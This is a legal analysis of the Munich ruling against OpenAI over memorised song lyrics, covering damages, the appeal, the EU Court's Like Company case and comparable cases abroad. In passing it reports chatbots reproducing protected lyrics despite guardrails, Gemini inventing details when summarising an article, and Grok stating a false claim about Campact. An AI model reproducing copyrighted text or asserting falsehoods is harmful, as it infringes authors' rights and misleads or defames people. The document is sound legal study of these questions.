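OpenAI argued that it had at most made an excusable mistake about the law. The court accepted that the law was unsettled but rejected the excuse (para. 233).

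The court applied a rule from a 2025 decision of the Federal Labour Court that a mistake about the law is excusable only if a careful person had no reason to expect the courts to disagree. The ordinary risk of losing a lawsuit does not excuse the mistake. The person must also examine the law closely and take legal advice where necessary. OpenAI had not claimed to have taken advice.

The lack of settled law counted against OpenAI. If scholars disagree about whether a use is lawful, a careful company has to expect that a court may find it unlawful.

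Even if a higher court found no negligence, OpenAI might still have to pay. GEMA made an alternative claim for unjust enrichment, seeking the return of what OpenAI had gained at its expense. This claim does not require fault, and in copyright cases it usually amounts to a reasonable licence fee. The lower court did not need to decide it.

### Three ways to calculate damages

Section 97(2) offers three ways to calculate damages: the rightholder's own loss, the infringer's profit, or the fee the infringer would have paid for a licence. GEMA can choose whichever it prefers but cannot combine them.

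To claim its own loss, GEMA would have to show what it or the writers would have earned without the infringement, which would be difficult. GEMA told the court that it had granted no licences for using these lyrics online, so it cannot easily argue that ChatGPT drew visitors away from lyrics websites that paid it. There is also no obvious reason why someone who reads the words of "Bochum" in a chat would stop listening to the song.

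The second method would give GEMA the profit that OpenAI made from the infringement. The disclosure order covers revenue but not costs, so GEMA would still not know the profit. (*KI-Urteil* reported that Suno has to disclose its profits, but LG München I ordered it to disclose revenue, as in the OpenAI case.) The parties would then argue about which costs OpenAI may deduct, and a service that runs at a loss might have no profit to hand over. GEMA could also claim only the part of the profit that came from using the lyrics. That part is probably small, because few people are likely to have subscribed to ChatGPT to read lyrics such as "Es schneit".

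The licence fee is probably the most practical method for GEMA, since it requires proof of neither GEMA's lost income nor OpenAI's profit. The court determines what reasonable parties would have agreed to pay for a licence covering the use that took place. It does not matter whether GEMA would have granted that licence or OpenAI would have bought it. Judges may estimate the amount under § 287 of the Code of Civil Procedure, but they need some facts to base the estimate on.

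### An example with invented numbers

The result depends heavily on what the imaginary licence charges for. Suppose ChatGPT earned €400 million in Germany over three years and gave 8 billion answers there, an average of 5 cents per answer. Suppose 100,000 of those answers contained protected parts of the nine lyrics. These figures and the fees in the table are invented, except for the 30 per cent rate, which comes from GEMA's licence model for AI music.

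| Basis of the fee | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents per display | 100,000 × €0.10 | €10,000 |
| 30 per cent of revenue from the answers with lyrics | 100,000 × €0.05 × 30% | €1,500 |
| 30 per cent of all revenue | €400 million × 30% | €120 million |
| €2,000 a year for each lyric in the model | 9 × €2,000 × 3 | €54,000 |

No court is likely to award €120 million for nine lyrics that appeared in one answer out of every 80,000. The revenue has to be divided, and the second row does this by the number of answers. This treats every answer as equally valuable, although a subscriber may pay mainly for programming help and ask for a song once a year. It also spreads the subscribers' money over answers to people who pay nothing.

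A fee per display avoids this problem because it does not depend on OpenAI's revenue. However, it requires a reliable count of displays, which OpenAI may be unable to provide. The parties would also have to decide whether four lines of "Männer" should cost as much as most of "Atemlos". The figures OpenAI has to disclose would help with this.

Neither method includes a fee for the copies in the models, but an annual fee for each lyric would cover them. In the example, this annual fee is more than five times the fee per display, so the ruling on memorisation could affect damages more than the number of people who saw the lyrics does.

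OpenAI could argue that a model may lawfully learn much of what it learns from a lyric, because copyright does not protect the general patterns of German. On that view, GEMA could charge for the memorised text but not for what the lyrics contributed to ChatGPT's general ability in German. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the two separately.

### GEMA's licence model for AI music

GEMA already has a published price for generative AI licences. It introduced the licence model in September 2024, two months before its warning letter to OpenAI. According to GEMA's *Two components*, no collecting society had introduced such a model before.

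For the first component, GEMA asks the AI provider for 30 per cent of its net income from the model or system, including subscription fees. If there is little or no income, the provider pays a minimum fee based on how much output the system produces. The licence is meant for every provider operating in the German market, wherever it trained its model.

The second component covers later uses of AI-generated music, such as background music in shops or uploads to music platforms. GEMA wants rightholders to receive at least as much from these uses as they would from music made entirely by people.

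The second component suits a music generator but has little to do with a chatbot that displays the words of a song. GEMA told the court that the licence model does not apply to the nine lyrics, and denied wanting to impose any particular licence model through the lawsuit. OpenAI, which considered the model unreasonable, could quote these statements if GEMA later used the 30 per cent rate to calculate its damages.

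The 30 per cent rate would be hard to justify for ChatGPT in any case, because music is a music generator's whole product but only a small part of what a general chatbot is for. If newspapers, book authors, photographers and musicians each asked for 30 per cent of ChatGPT's income, the total would be 120 per cent. A court could more easily borrow the idea behind the minimum fee, because a payment linked to the amount of output resembles a fee per display.

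A published price also shows only what the seller wants to receive. Judges would give it more weight if AI companies had been paying it, but there is little sign of that for text. VG WORT, the German collecting society for authors and publishers of written works, knew of only isolated licence agreements between individual rightholders and AI providers.

The music business has moved faster on licensing. Schwarzkopp (2026) reported in *Der KI-Round-up* on 3 December that the major music companies and some nearly as large now have licence deals with several AI companies. These deals could help a court estimate a fee if their terms became known. But much of the use in this case, which began in November 2022, predates them, and the price of a music catalogue would not directly show what nine lyrics are worth.

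GEMA also offers a licensed training dataset called PLAI. GEMA intends it for tools that help musicians with tasks such as transcription, not tools that generate music, so its price would be no better guide to damages.

### What happens if the parties do not agree?

Once GEMA has the figures, it can choose a method of calculating damages and demand a sum. If OpenAI refuses to pay, GEMA has to sue again, because the declaration doesn't set an amount. If the declaration has become final by then, OpenAI can dispute the amount but not its liability. If OpenAI wins its appeal, GEMA loses its claim to damages.

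GEMA would have plenty of time to file a second lawsuit, since a claim declared in a final German judgment generally expires only after 30 years. It might first have to take the dispute to an arbitration board at the German Patent and Trade Mark Office, which German law generally requires before a lawsuit if the dispute depends on a collecting society's tariff.

The damages for nine lyrics might not cover the cost of a second case. GEMA would probably gain more from using the declaration to negotiate a licence for its wider repertoire. It describes its lawsuits as test cases, brought when it cannot reach an amicable solution and meant to benefit other rightholders too.

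Claiming damages song by song for GEMA's whole repertoire would be much harder, because GEMA would first have to find out which other works OpenAI had used. GEMA's chief lawyer, Kai Welp, said in an interview for ZEVEDI's *Generative KI und die Musikbranche* that GEMA does not know whose works the training data contain. With a licence for the whole repertoire, neither side would have to identify the individual works, at least for future use.

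GEMA and OpenAI do not appear to have announced any payment, settlement or licence by early December 2026.

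## Could the appeal or the EU's Court of Justice change the result?

OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court under case number 6 U 3662/25 e. It was still pending at the end of July 2026, and no hearing, stay, decision or settlement appears to have become public by early December. OpenAI told the first-instance court that the appeal hearing was about 18 months away, which would mean roughly May 2027 (LG München I, paragraph 314). But OpenAI was arguing for a larger security, which gave it a reason to estimate a long wait.

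Neither side appears to have commented publicly on the appeal's progress, and German courts do not publish the parties' written submissions. OpenAI will presumably repeat most of the arguments the court rejected in 2025.

The appeal court can examine every legal question afresh, but it normally has to accept the facts the first court found unless there are specific reasons to doubt them. This helps GEMA, because the finding that the models had retained the lyrics is one of fact. Whether retained lyrics count as a copy is a question of law, so the appeal court can reconsider it. The case could then go to the Federal Court of Justice, and because most of the legal questions come from EU directives, the EU Court of Justice may ultimately decide them.

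### Why the Munich judges did not ask the EU Court

A national court that is unsure about EU law can pause its case and put questions to the EU Court. The national court then decides the case in line with the answers. GEMA, not OpenAI, asked the Munich chamber to refer questions in a submission of 12 June 2025.

The chamber refused to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice (paragraphs 309 to 312), as a first-instance court may. It said that the Court's existing guidance left it with no doubts about reproduction or communication to the public. It also thought that the text and data mining exception so clearly did not apply that there was no need to ask the Court what the exception meant.

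This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 233, where the same judges accepted that the law was unsettled. There they asked whether OpenAI could safely assume that it was acting lawfully, whereas in paragraph 311 they asked whether they themselves had doubts, so they could consistently find the law clear while accepting that others disputed it. Still, the result is uncomfortable for OpenAI, which should apparently have known that the law was uncertain, although the court found it too clear to refer to the Court of Justice.

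The chamber was entitled to refuse a referral, but the Federal Court of Justice would find it harder to do so. A court of last instance must refer an open question of EU law unless the answer leaves no reasonable doubt. To rely on that exception, it must be convinced that courts in other member states would find the answer equally obvious, and it could hardly be convinced of that on the question of copies inside a language model.

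GEMA wanted a reference mainly because a Hungarian court had already sent the EU Court questions about AI and copyright, and GEMA thought that court had described the technology imprecisely. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had a similar complaint. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* called the Hungarian reference "factually murky" and criticised it for mixing up chatbots, language models and search engines.

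The Munich judges were convinced that the EU Court would still address the core of the problem, which they described as training a model on protected material. That now looks unlikely, because the Court's adviser has recommended that it not answer the training questions.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The Hungarian case is *Like Company v Google Ireland* (C-250/25), the first about generative AI to reach the EU Court. Like Company runs several web portals funded by advertising, including one with free articles about Lake Balaton. In July 2023, that portal reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

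Someone later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article. The chatbot described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula and critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment, none of which was in the article. It also gave the pool's volume as 1,000 cubic metres, but a pool with the dimensions it gave, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, would hold 1,875.

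Like Company accuses Google of infringing its rights continuously from 13 June 2023 to 31 May 2024. It relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the 2019 copyright directive, which covers internet services' online use of press publications. According to Rijo, the company confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles, though Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case* described them as copyrighted. The press publishers' right uses the InfoSoc Directive's concepts of reproduction and making available, so the EU Court's answers will matter for song lyrics too.

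The Budapest court referred four questions in April 2025. The two about training are whether it involves copying that the publisher can forbid and whether the text and data mining exception permits that copying.

The other two questions concern the chatbot's answers. The Hungarian judges ask whether an answer that partly matches a press article communicates it to the public, even if the system only predicts the next word. They also ask whether the provider makes a reproduction when a user's prompt quotes or refers to an article and the answer displays some or all of it. OpenAI and GEMA disagreed about almost the same point.

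Google's defence also resembles OpenAI's. Google argues that any similarity between Gemini's answers and the articles is incidental or a hallucination, according to Mondaq. The EU Court heard the case on 10 March 2026 in its Grand Chamber, a large panel of judges, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*. Courthouse News reported that a judge asked Google's lawyers whether they acknowledged the risk that a model memorises text. They answered that memorisation cannot be completely ruled out in statistical systems, but that there was no evidence of it here.

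GEMA had much better evidence, not least because OpenAI accepted that the lyrics were in its training data. Nobody has shown that Gemini was trained on the dolphin article, and it presumably fetched the article from the web. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the connection between these facts and the training question "spurious at best".

### What the Advocate General advised

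The Advocate General delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges began deliberating that day and will give judgment later. The opinion does not bind them, although the Court often follows such opinions (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*).

Szpunar considered the two training questions inadmissible because they were hypothetical. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of a press publication. For completeness, he added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. Cornelißen reports that developers may not, however, take texts from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Rightholders can also still object. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional and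 that he might refine them in future cases.

In July 2025, Verfassungsblog (2025) predicted that the EU Court would decide whether the exception covers generative AI training. It also described as unresolved whether a trained model is itself a copy. If the judges follow the advice on admissibility, they will not answer either question.

The Advocate General assesses the chatbot's answers starting from the principle that publishers have no monopoly on news. According to the Court of Justice's press release, he first asks whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall. He then asks whether the answer merely reports facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. For the right of making available, he generally looks for answers that do this systematically. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary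 probably fails this test, so Like Company could win on the legal questions and still lose its case.

Whether the provider is responsible depends on its business model and its precautions, which he expects to be credible and effective.

Schrepel (2026) criticises the opinion in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counting 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, which Schrepel says no competition authority has found. The objection is weaker in music, where GEMA bargains for all its members at once, but it could make the judges more cautious about relying on rightholders to protect themselves.

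### How the opinion would affect the Munich ruling

OpenAI will probably welcome the remarks on training most. They conflict with the Munich court's suggestion in paragraph 209 that the exception might not cover training on protected works at all if developers cannot prevent memorisation.

The court's narrower holding, that the exception does not cover lyrics kept in the finished model, is easier to defend. Permission to copy a text for analysis does not obviously include permission to keep it in a commercial product. The press release does not report a view on whether a trained model is itself a copy.

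If a higher court extended the exception to memorised lyrics, the result could depend on whether GEMA's objection to data mining was valid, which the Munich judges left open. GEMA obtained the authority to object only in May 2022, and in 2023 its tariff terms required licensees to declare an objection too. A court would have to establish when the developers collected each lyric, and whether an objection on GEMA's website could protect copies on other people's websites. GEMA might succeed for OpenAI's model 4o, released in 2024, but fail for model 4, released in March 2023.

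The exception would not rescue the outputs in any case, because showing lyrics to users is not data mining.

Most of the songs would meet the Advocate General's test for answers. Someone who asks for the chorus of "Es schneit" and receives it doesn't need to look it up elsewhere. The four lines of "Männer" are different, because anyone who wanted the song would still have to find the rest.

However, whether an answer replaces the original probably should not matter for lyrics. Unlike the press publishers' right, which protects an investment, copyright protects an author's creative choices. In *Mio* and *konektra*, the EU's Court of Justice asked only whether creative elements of the original were recognisable in the alleged copy.

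The opinion also supports GEMA on consent. According to Rijo, the Advocate General rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly license chatbots to reuse them. OpenAI had made much the same argument about lyrics.

### Which findings depend on which?

LG München I made several separate findings, and a higher court could reject one and leave the others in place. The table shows what would probably happen to the bans if each finding were rejected.

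| If a higher court held that... | Copies in the models | Copies in the answers | Making available |
|---|---|---|---|
| memorised lyrics are not copies in law | Ban falls | Ban survives | Ban survives |
| the data mining exception covers memorised lyrics | Depends on GEMA's objection | Ban survives | Ban survives |
| GEMA had not proved that the models retained the lyrics | Ban falls | Needs new reasons | Needs new reasons |
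| the answers reached no public | Ban survives | Ban survives, perhaps in part | Ban falls |
| users make the copies in the answers | Ban survives | Ban falls | Ban survives |
| the Advocate General's test decides who is responsible for answers | Ban survives | Depends on precautions | Depends on precautions |

If the higher court found no copy of the lyrics in the model, the effect would depend on its reason. If it held that numbers spread across a network are not legally a copy, the lyrics in the answers would still have come from OpenAI's training. OpenAI would still control the copying under the German test, and making a work available requires no stored copy. GEMA would lose the first ban and the related disclosure and damages. It would probably also have to pay a much larger share of the costs, because the lower court set equal security for the two bans, following GEMA's own figures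 for the relative value of its claims.

A finding that the models had not retained the lyrics would weaken the ruling far more. The Munich court needed its finding that they had in order to rule out coincidence, reject the argument that ChatGPT had created the text independently and treat the prompt as a mere trigger. But OpenAI would have to give the appeal court specific reasons to doubt that finding. Its complaints about how GEMA's lawyers ran their tests might weaken the evidence for "Männer", but they hardly explain the long passage from "Über den Wolken".

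A ruling that each answer is private, and so not communicated to the public, would not free OpenAI from liability for copying, because reproduction does not require an audience. It would strengthen the case for the German control test, which the Federal Court of Justice applies only when nobody has infringed the right of communication to the public. The fallback based on *Ocilion* would be weaker, because it concerns access for an indefinite number of people.

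OpenAI might then turn to the exemption in EU law for some temporary copies that are a necessary part of a technical process. Google relies on this exemption in *Like Company*. The Munich court did not discuss it when considering the exceptions for outputs. In 2014, the EU Court applied it to the copies a computer makes on its screen and in its cache when someone reads a website. If it also covered the lyrics in the working memory of a user's device, GEMA would be left mainly with the copies in the chat history, which OpenAI keeps only for registered users.

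GEMA would have a good answer, since the EU Court accepted the exemption in 2014 partly because the website's publisher already needed the author's permission to communicate the work to the public. If a chatbot's answers were not public, its operator would not need that permission, and the author would lose that protection as well.

**An EU test could replace the control test.** The control test is the part of the output ruling that the Hungarian case is most likely to affect. The Advocate General applies his test of responsibility to copying as well as to making works available. If the EU Court adopts his test, German courts could hardly keep using control, a concept from criminal law, to decide who makes the copy in a chatbot's answer.

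LG München I thought that OpenAI would also be liable under EU law, but the judges had only *Ocilion* to rely on, not a test that considers precautions. The Munich test and the Advocate General's would differ most clearly when a simple prompt produces a lyric despite a good filter. The operator is liable under the Munich test but might not be under the Advocate General's. Conversely, if a user pastes in half a verse, the user might be the one in control under the Munich test, but an operator with no safeguards could still be responsible under the Advocate General's.

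OpenAI would not necessarily win on the facts of this case. GEMA could argue that answering questions is ChatGPT's business, citing the slogan "Get answers", and that a request for lyrics is an ordinary question. OpenAI would reply that it sells answers, not memorised texts. OpenAI's precautions would then matter more, but the Munich judgment contains little about how well they worked. GEMA's lawyers obtained lyrics by asking for a song by its title, which suggests the precautions were not effective for these lyrics. A newer model later refused to provide "Atemlos" on copyright grounds, so at least by then OpenAI could block such requests.

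The appeal court would probably have to hear evidence on what OpenAI could have done at different times. It might find the company responsible for answers given in 2023 but not for a rare failure after better safeguards were in place. Such a finding would reduce the damages but have less effect on the ban, because OpenAI has not given the binding promise that German law requires to remove the risk of repetition.

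The EU Court's judgment in *Like Company* may well arrive before the Munich appeal hearing, and the appeal court could pause the case to wait for it. The judgment will bind German courts that face the same questions. If it doesn't address the trained model, as the Advocate General recommends, a German court would have to make a new reference to settle that point. The opinion in *Like Company* came 19 months after the reference. If the Munich appeal court sent its own questions in mid-2027 and the EU Court worked at the same pace, OpenAI and GEMA would not know until 2029 whether a language model can contain a copy of a song.

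## How have other courts divided responsibility between AI companies and users?

Courts outside Germany have heard versions of OpenAI's argument that the user makes the copy. No English or American court appears to have finally decided who makes the copy when an AI system returns a protected text or picture to a user. But judges have ruled on closely related points, and some considered what the company intended or knew rather than who controlled the content.

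### Getty's watermarks in England

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text prompts. Getty objected to the model's training and to generated pictures that it said copied its photographs. Some generated pictures showed a distorted version of the watermark that Getty or its subsidiary iStock prints across previews.

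Getty dropped its copyright claim over outputs before the closing speeches. Stability had blocked the specific prompts that claim concerned, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025). So the judge, Joanna Smith, never decided whether Stability or the user would have made the copies. In Munich, blocking the prompts would not have been enough to avoid a ban.

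The trade mark claim went ahead and raised a similar question, because Getty had to show that Stability itself had used the marks in the course of trade. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Stability argued that users control the outputs by writing the prompts. The judge rejected this on 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling. She held that entering a prompt in line with Stable Diffusion's terms of use does not give the user control over the output, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The outputs depended on how the model worked, which depended on training data that Stability had chosen. According to Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, she left room to hold users responsible if they deliberately set out to get infringing pictures.

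This is very close to the Munich court's reasoning, including the exception for users who provoke an output. But the two courts disagreed about the model itself. The English judge held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because it does not store Getty's photographs, as Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) explains. She still held Stability responsible for the watermarks, so in her view a company can control an output without keeping a copy of the original. That helps GEMA if a higher German court rejects the finding that OpenAI's models contain copies of the lyrics.

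The Getty ruling is weaker support than it first appears, because trade mark law is concerned with who presents a sign to customers, and a company can do that without making a copy in the copyright sense. Getty's success was also small. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes the infringement as limited and historic, confined to watermarks from certain versions of the model.

The parties argued over Getty's test prompts, much as GEMA and OpenAI argued over GEMA's. The English judge wanted evidence that real users in the United Kingdom had encountered the watermarks, and she found none for the later models. GEMA did not need such evidence for its claim that OpenAI had made the lyrics available.

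### Who makes the copy in American law?

In the United States, a company can infringe copyright directly without knowing it. Courts limit this strict rule by requiring "volitional conduct", which most of them treat as a matter of causation rather than intention. The defendant must have done something that directly causes the copy, beyond running a system that other people use.

The closest precedent for OpenAI's library photocopier comparison is *Cartoon Network v CSC Holdings*, a 2008 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. A cable company let customers record programmes on its servers. The court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording, because giving a command to a machine that obeys automatically is different from asking an employee to make a copy. The company chose which channels to carry, but the court did not think this made it the copier.

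This precedent is awkward for GEMA because the cable company supplied both the programmes and the recorder, whereas the German radio recorder only captured what others broadcast. GEMA could answer that the cable company did not choose which programmes the channels showed, while OpenAI's group chose its models' training data.

Justice Antonin Scalia drew a more helpful distinction in his 2014 dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v Aereo*, a Supreme Court case about streaming television. He wrote that copy shops and video-on-demand services both respond automatically to customers, but video-on-demand services can be direct infringers because they "choose the content".

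ChatGPT falls between the two. The lyrics were in the system before the user arrived, as films are on a streaming service. But OpenAI did not offer "Junge" to customers in a catalogue, and it regards the lyrics' appearance in ChatGPT's output as a fault. The federal appeals court for California and other western states asks, among other things, whether the company selected the material or instigated the copying. A judge could reasonably decide either way about lyrics collected in bulk with other web pages.

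### *Cox v Sony* and the liability of helpers

If the user is the direct infringer, the rightholder can still try to hold the company liable for contributing to the infringement. Until March 2026, many American courts accepted such a claim if the company knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it.

In *Cox Communications v Sony Music Entertainment*, the Supreme Court narrowed this rule sharply. Cox, an internet provider, kept serving subscribers after record companies had repeatedly reported them for piracy, and in 2019 a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. On 25 March 2026, the Court held that contributory liability requires intent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a rightholder can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or provided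 a service tailored to it. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, Cox had done neither, since internet access has many lawful uses.

All the justices agreed that Cox should win. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that courts should keep the material-contribution test and remain free to recognise other forms of secondary liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

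The decision concerned a company that carried other people's files, and it did not address who makes the copy when a model generates the text itself. It made that question much more important, because if a court decides that the user made the copy, rightholders can no longer rely on the company's knowledge to hold it liable.

### Song lyrics in *Concord v Anthropic*

The American case most like GEMA's began in October 2023, when Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, over lyrics to 499 songs. The publishers complained about the use of the lyrics in training and about Claude's answers.

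In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee initially dismissed the publishers' claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement. According to *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (Hussain and Gordils, 2025), the publishers had not identified specific infringements by users, and their own investigators had written some of the prompts.

GEMA's test chats would have had the same weakness if the Munich court had not treated OpenAI as the party that copied the lyrics. A claim that a company helped users infringe requires a user who infringed, and an investigator working for the rightholder is unlikely to qualify.

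The publishers amended their complaint, and in October 2025 the judge let the claims proceed. She found it plausible that Anthropic had knowingly allowed Claude to return lyrics and had profited from it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Anthropic's guardrails, meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, supported the inference that the company knew about the problem. Under a test based on knowledge, a precaution can therefore be evidence against the company that takes it. Anthropic had agreed in January 2025 to maintain guardrails while the case continued, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026).

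*Cox* then removed most of the value of that victory. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026) withdrew both claims about users' infringement on 20 April 2026, less than four weeks after the Supreme Court ruled. Because the dismissal was with prejudice, the publishers cannot bring those claims again. One claim was for contributory infringement, and the other was for vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits from an infringement it has the right and ability to control.

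The claim over Claude's answers now depends on direct infringement. The publishers want the judge to rule without a trial that the outputs infringe, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cites its guardrails, which it says it later strengthened.

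If the judge accepts the first of these arguments, the publishers will have no fallback for the outputs. OpenAI's similar argument in Munich posed less risk to GEMA, which could still have relied on the right of making available.

Judge Lee heard the parties on 21 October 2026 but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Anthropic relies on fair use, the American defence that allows some copying without permission. At another hearing on 30 October, the judge called its fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She appears not to have ruled on the outputs by early December.

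The publishers have a second case against Anthropic, covering 20,517 works. According to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026), Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the part about Claude's answers because the complaint gave no example of an infringing output. On 4 November 2026 the judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss the claim that it downloaded lyrics from pirate libraries, so that claim presumably continues.

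GEMA submitted a chat for each of its songs, but nine songs are much easier to test than 20,517.

### Newspaper articles in the *New York Times* case

The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, and other newspapers have brought similar claims before the same judge, Sidney Stein. In many of its examples, the Times prompted the model with the opening of one of its articles, and the model continued the text almost word for word. GEMA's lawyers did not include any of the lyrics in their prompts. If they had, the Munich court would have had to consider whether the user had provoked the continuation.

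In April 2025, Judge Stein refused to dismiss the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by users. He found such infringement plausible based on the newspapers' examples and "widely publicized" cases of users getting protected text, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). He required less on this point than Judge Lee had the month before.

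In a December 2025 ruling on a related lawsuit by the publisher Ziff Davis, Judge Stein again asked whether OpenAI knew or should have known what users were doing. *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025), a post on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, warned that *Cox* might make this test wrong.

After the newspapers gave up their material-contribution theory, the Times and the Daily News tried to add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the judge refused in August 2026. He found that they had not shown good cause for changing their case so late, so he did not decide whether a chatbot could ever count as a service tailored to infringement.

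On 4 September 2026, all sides asked for judgment without a trial. OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). The count suggests that few people use ChatGPT to get newspaper articles word for word, which matters for damages and fair use. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when someone tries, because most of the chats presumably had nothing to do with the newspapers. Judge Stein had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

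In November 2025, another judge of the same New York court, Colleen McMahon, refused to dismiss a direct claim over outputs brought by Condé Nast and other publishers against Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Condé Nast Copyright Lawsuit Over Cohere's AI Training Advances* (2025). She decided only that the complaint was good enough to proceed, not who the copier is.

### Two Ultraman cases in China

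Two of the first Chinese rulings on AI outputs concerned pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the earlier case on 8 February 2024. The defendant ran a website where paying members could generate pictures with a model it accessed through another company's service. The character's Chinese licensee asked the site to generate Ultraman and received pictures substantially similar to the character.

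The court held that the website's operator had itself infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation. It considered the operator's care separately, when assessing damages. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require providers to take certain precautions, and this operator had no proper complaints channel, did not warn users against infringing and did not label the pictures as AI-generated. The court found it at fault and awarded 10,000 yuan, roughly €1,300.

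The order to stop is especially useful to compare with the Munich ruling. The operator had begun filtering the word "Ultraman", but entering the name of one version of the character still produced infringing pictures. The court required the operator to filter well enough that normal prompts about Ultraman would not produce such pictures. It did not order the operator to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model.

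In the Hangzhou case, users supplied the character. The defendant's platform let them upload pictures and train a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an existing image model a particular character or style. Some users made Ultraman LoRAs and shared them so that other people could generate new pictures of him.

The Hangzhou Internet Court therefore treated the platform as a helper, not the direct infringer, but still found it liable because the platform should have noticed the infringement and had not taken the necessary measures. The judges considered how well known Ultraman was, how visible the add-ons were on the platform and how the platform made money. They awarded 30,000 yuan, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in December 2024.

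The Guangzhou and Hangzhou courts used different labels, but differences in the facts help reconcile their rulings. In the Guangzhou case, users typed a name and the service supplied the character, much as ChatGPT supplied the lyrics. In the Hangzhou case, users supplied the pictures themselves, which makes that platform more like a host. The Guangzhou court went further than the Munich court in one respect by holding a company directly liable for the output of a model that someone else had trained.

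### False statements by chatbots in Germany

German courts have also considered who is responsible for false statements made by AI systems. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok claimed on the social network X that the campaigning organisation Campact was funded with taxpayers' money, which Campact denied. The court held that xAI had made the claim its own by publishing it on Grok's account.

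German courts normally apply this idea to someone who adopts another person's statement. The reasoning fits a little awkwardly here because no other person had made the statement. But treating it as xAI's own avoids the odd result that nobody made it. The court also did not need the notice rule that the Federal Court of Justice had applied to autocomplete suggestions.

The Kiel Regional Court had reached a similar conclusion in February 2024, in a case that did not involve a chatbot. A business information portal used software to process official register notices and wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The court held the portal's operator directly responsible, because it had chosen to publish information that its software had compiled without human review.

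The two cases suggest that German judges are reluctant to let a company blame automation for content that it presents as its service's answer. They don't show who makes a copy, because a falsehood may have no source in the training data, so the judges looked at who published it. Grok's post was also visible to anyone on X, while ChatGPT gave the lyrics to one user at a time in a private chat.

### How would the Munich facts fare elsewhere?

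The table sorts the rulings by what they require before a company is responsible for an output. Where a ruling combines several requirements, it lists the most important one.

| What liability depends on | Where courts have used it | Probable result on the Munich facts |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the content | Munich; *Getty*, for trade marks; perhaps American direct infringement | OpenAI liable in Germany and probably in England, uncertain in the United States |
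| Intent | *Cox*, for helping users infringe | OpenAI not liable |
| Knowledge | New York before *Cox*; Hangzhou | OpenAI probably liable from November 2024, less certainly before |
| Failure to take precautions | Guangzhou, for damages | OpenAI probably liable, depending on its safeguards |

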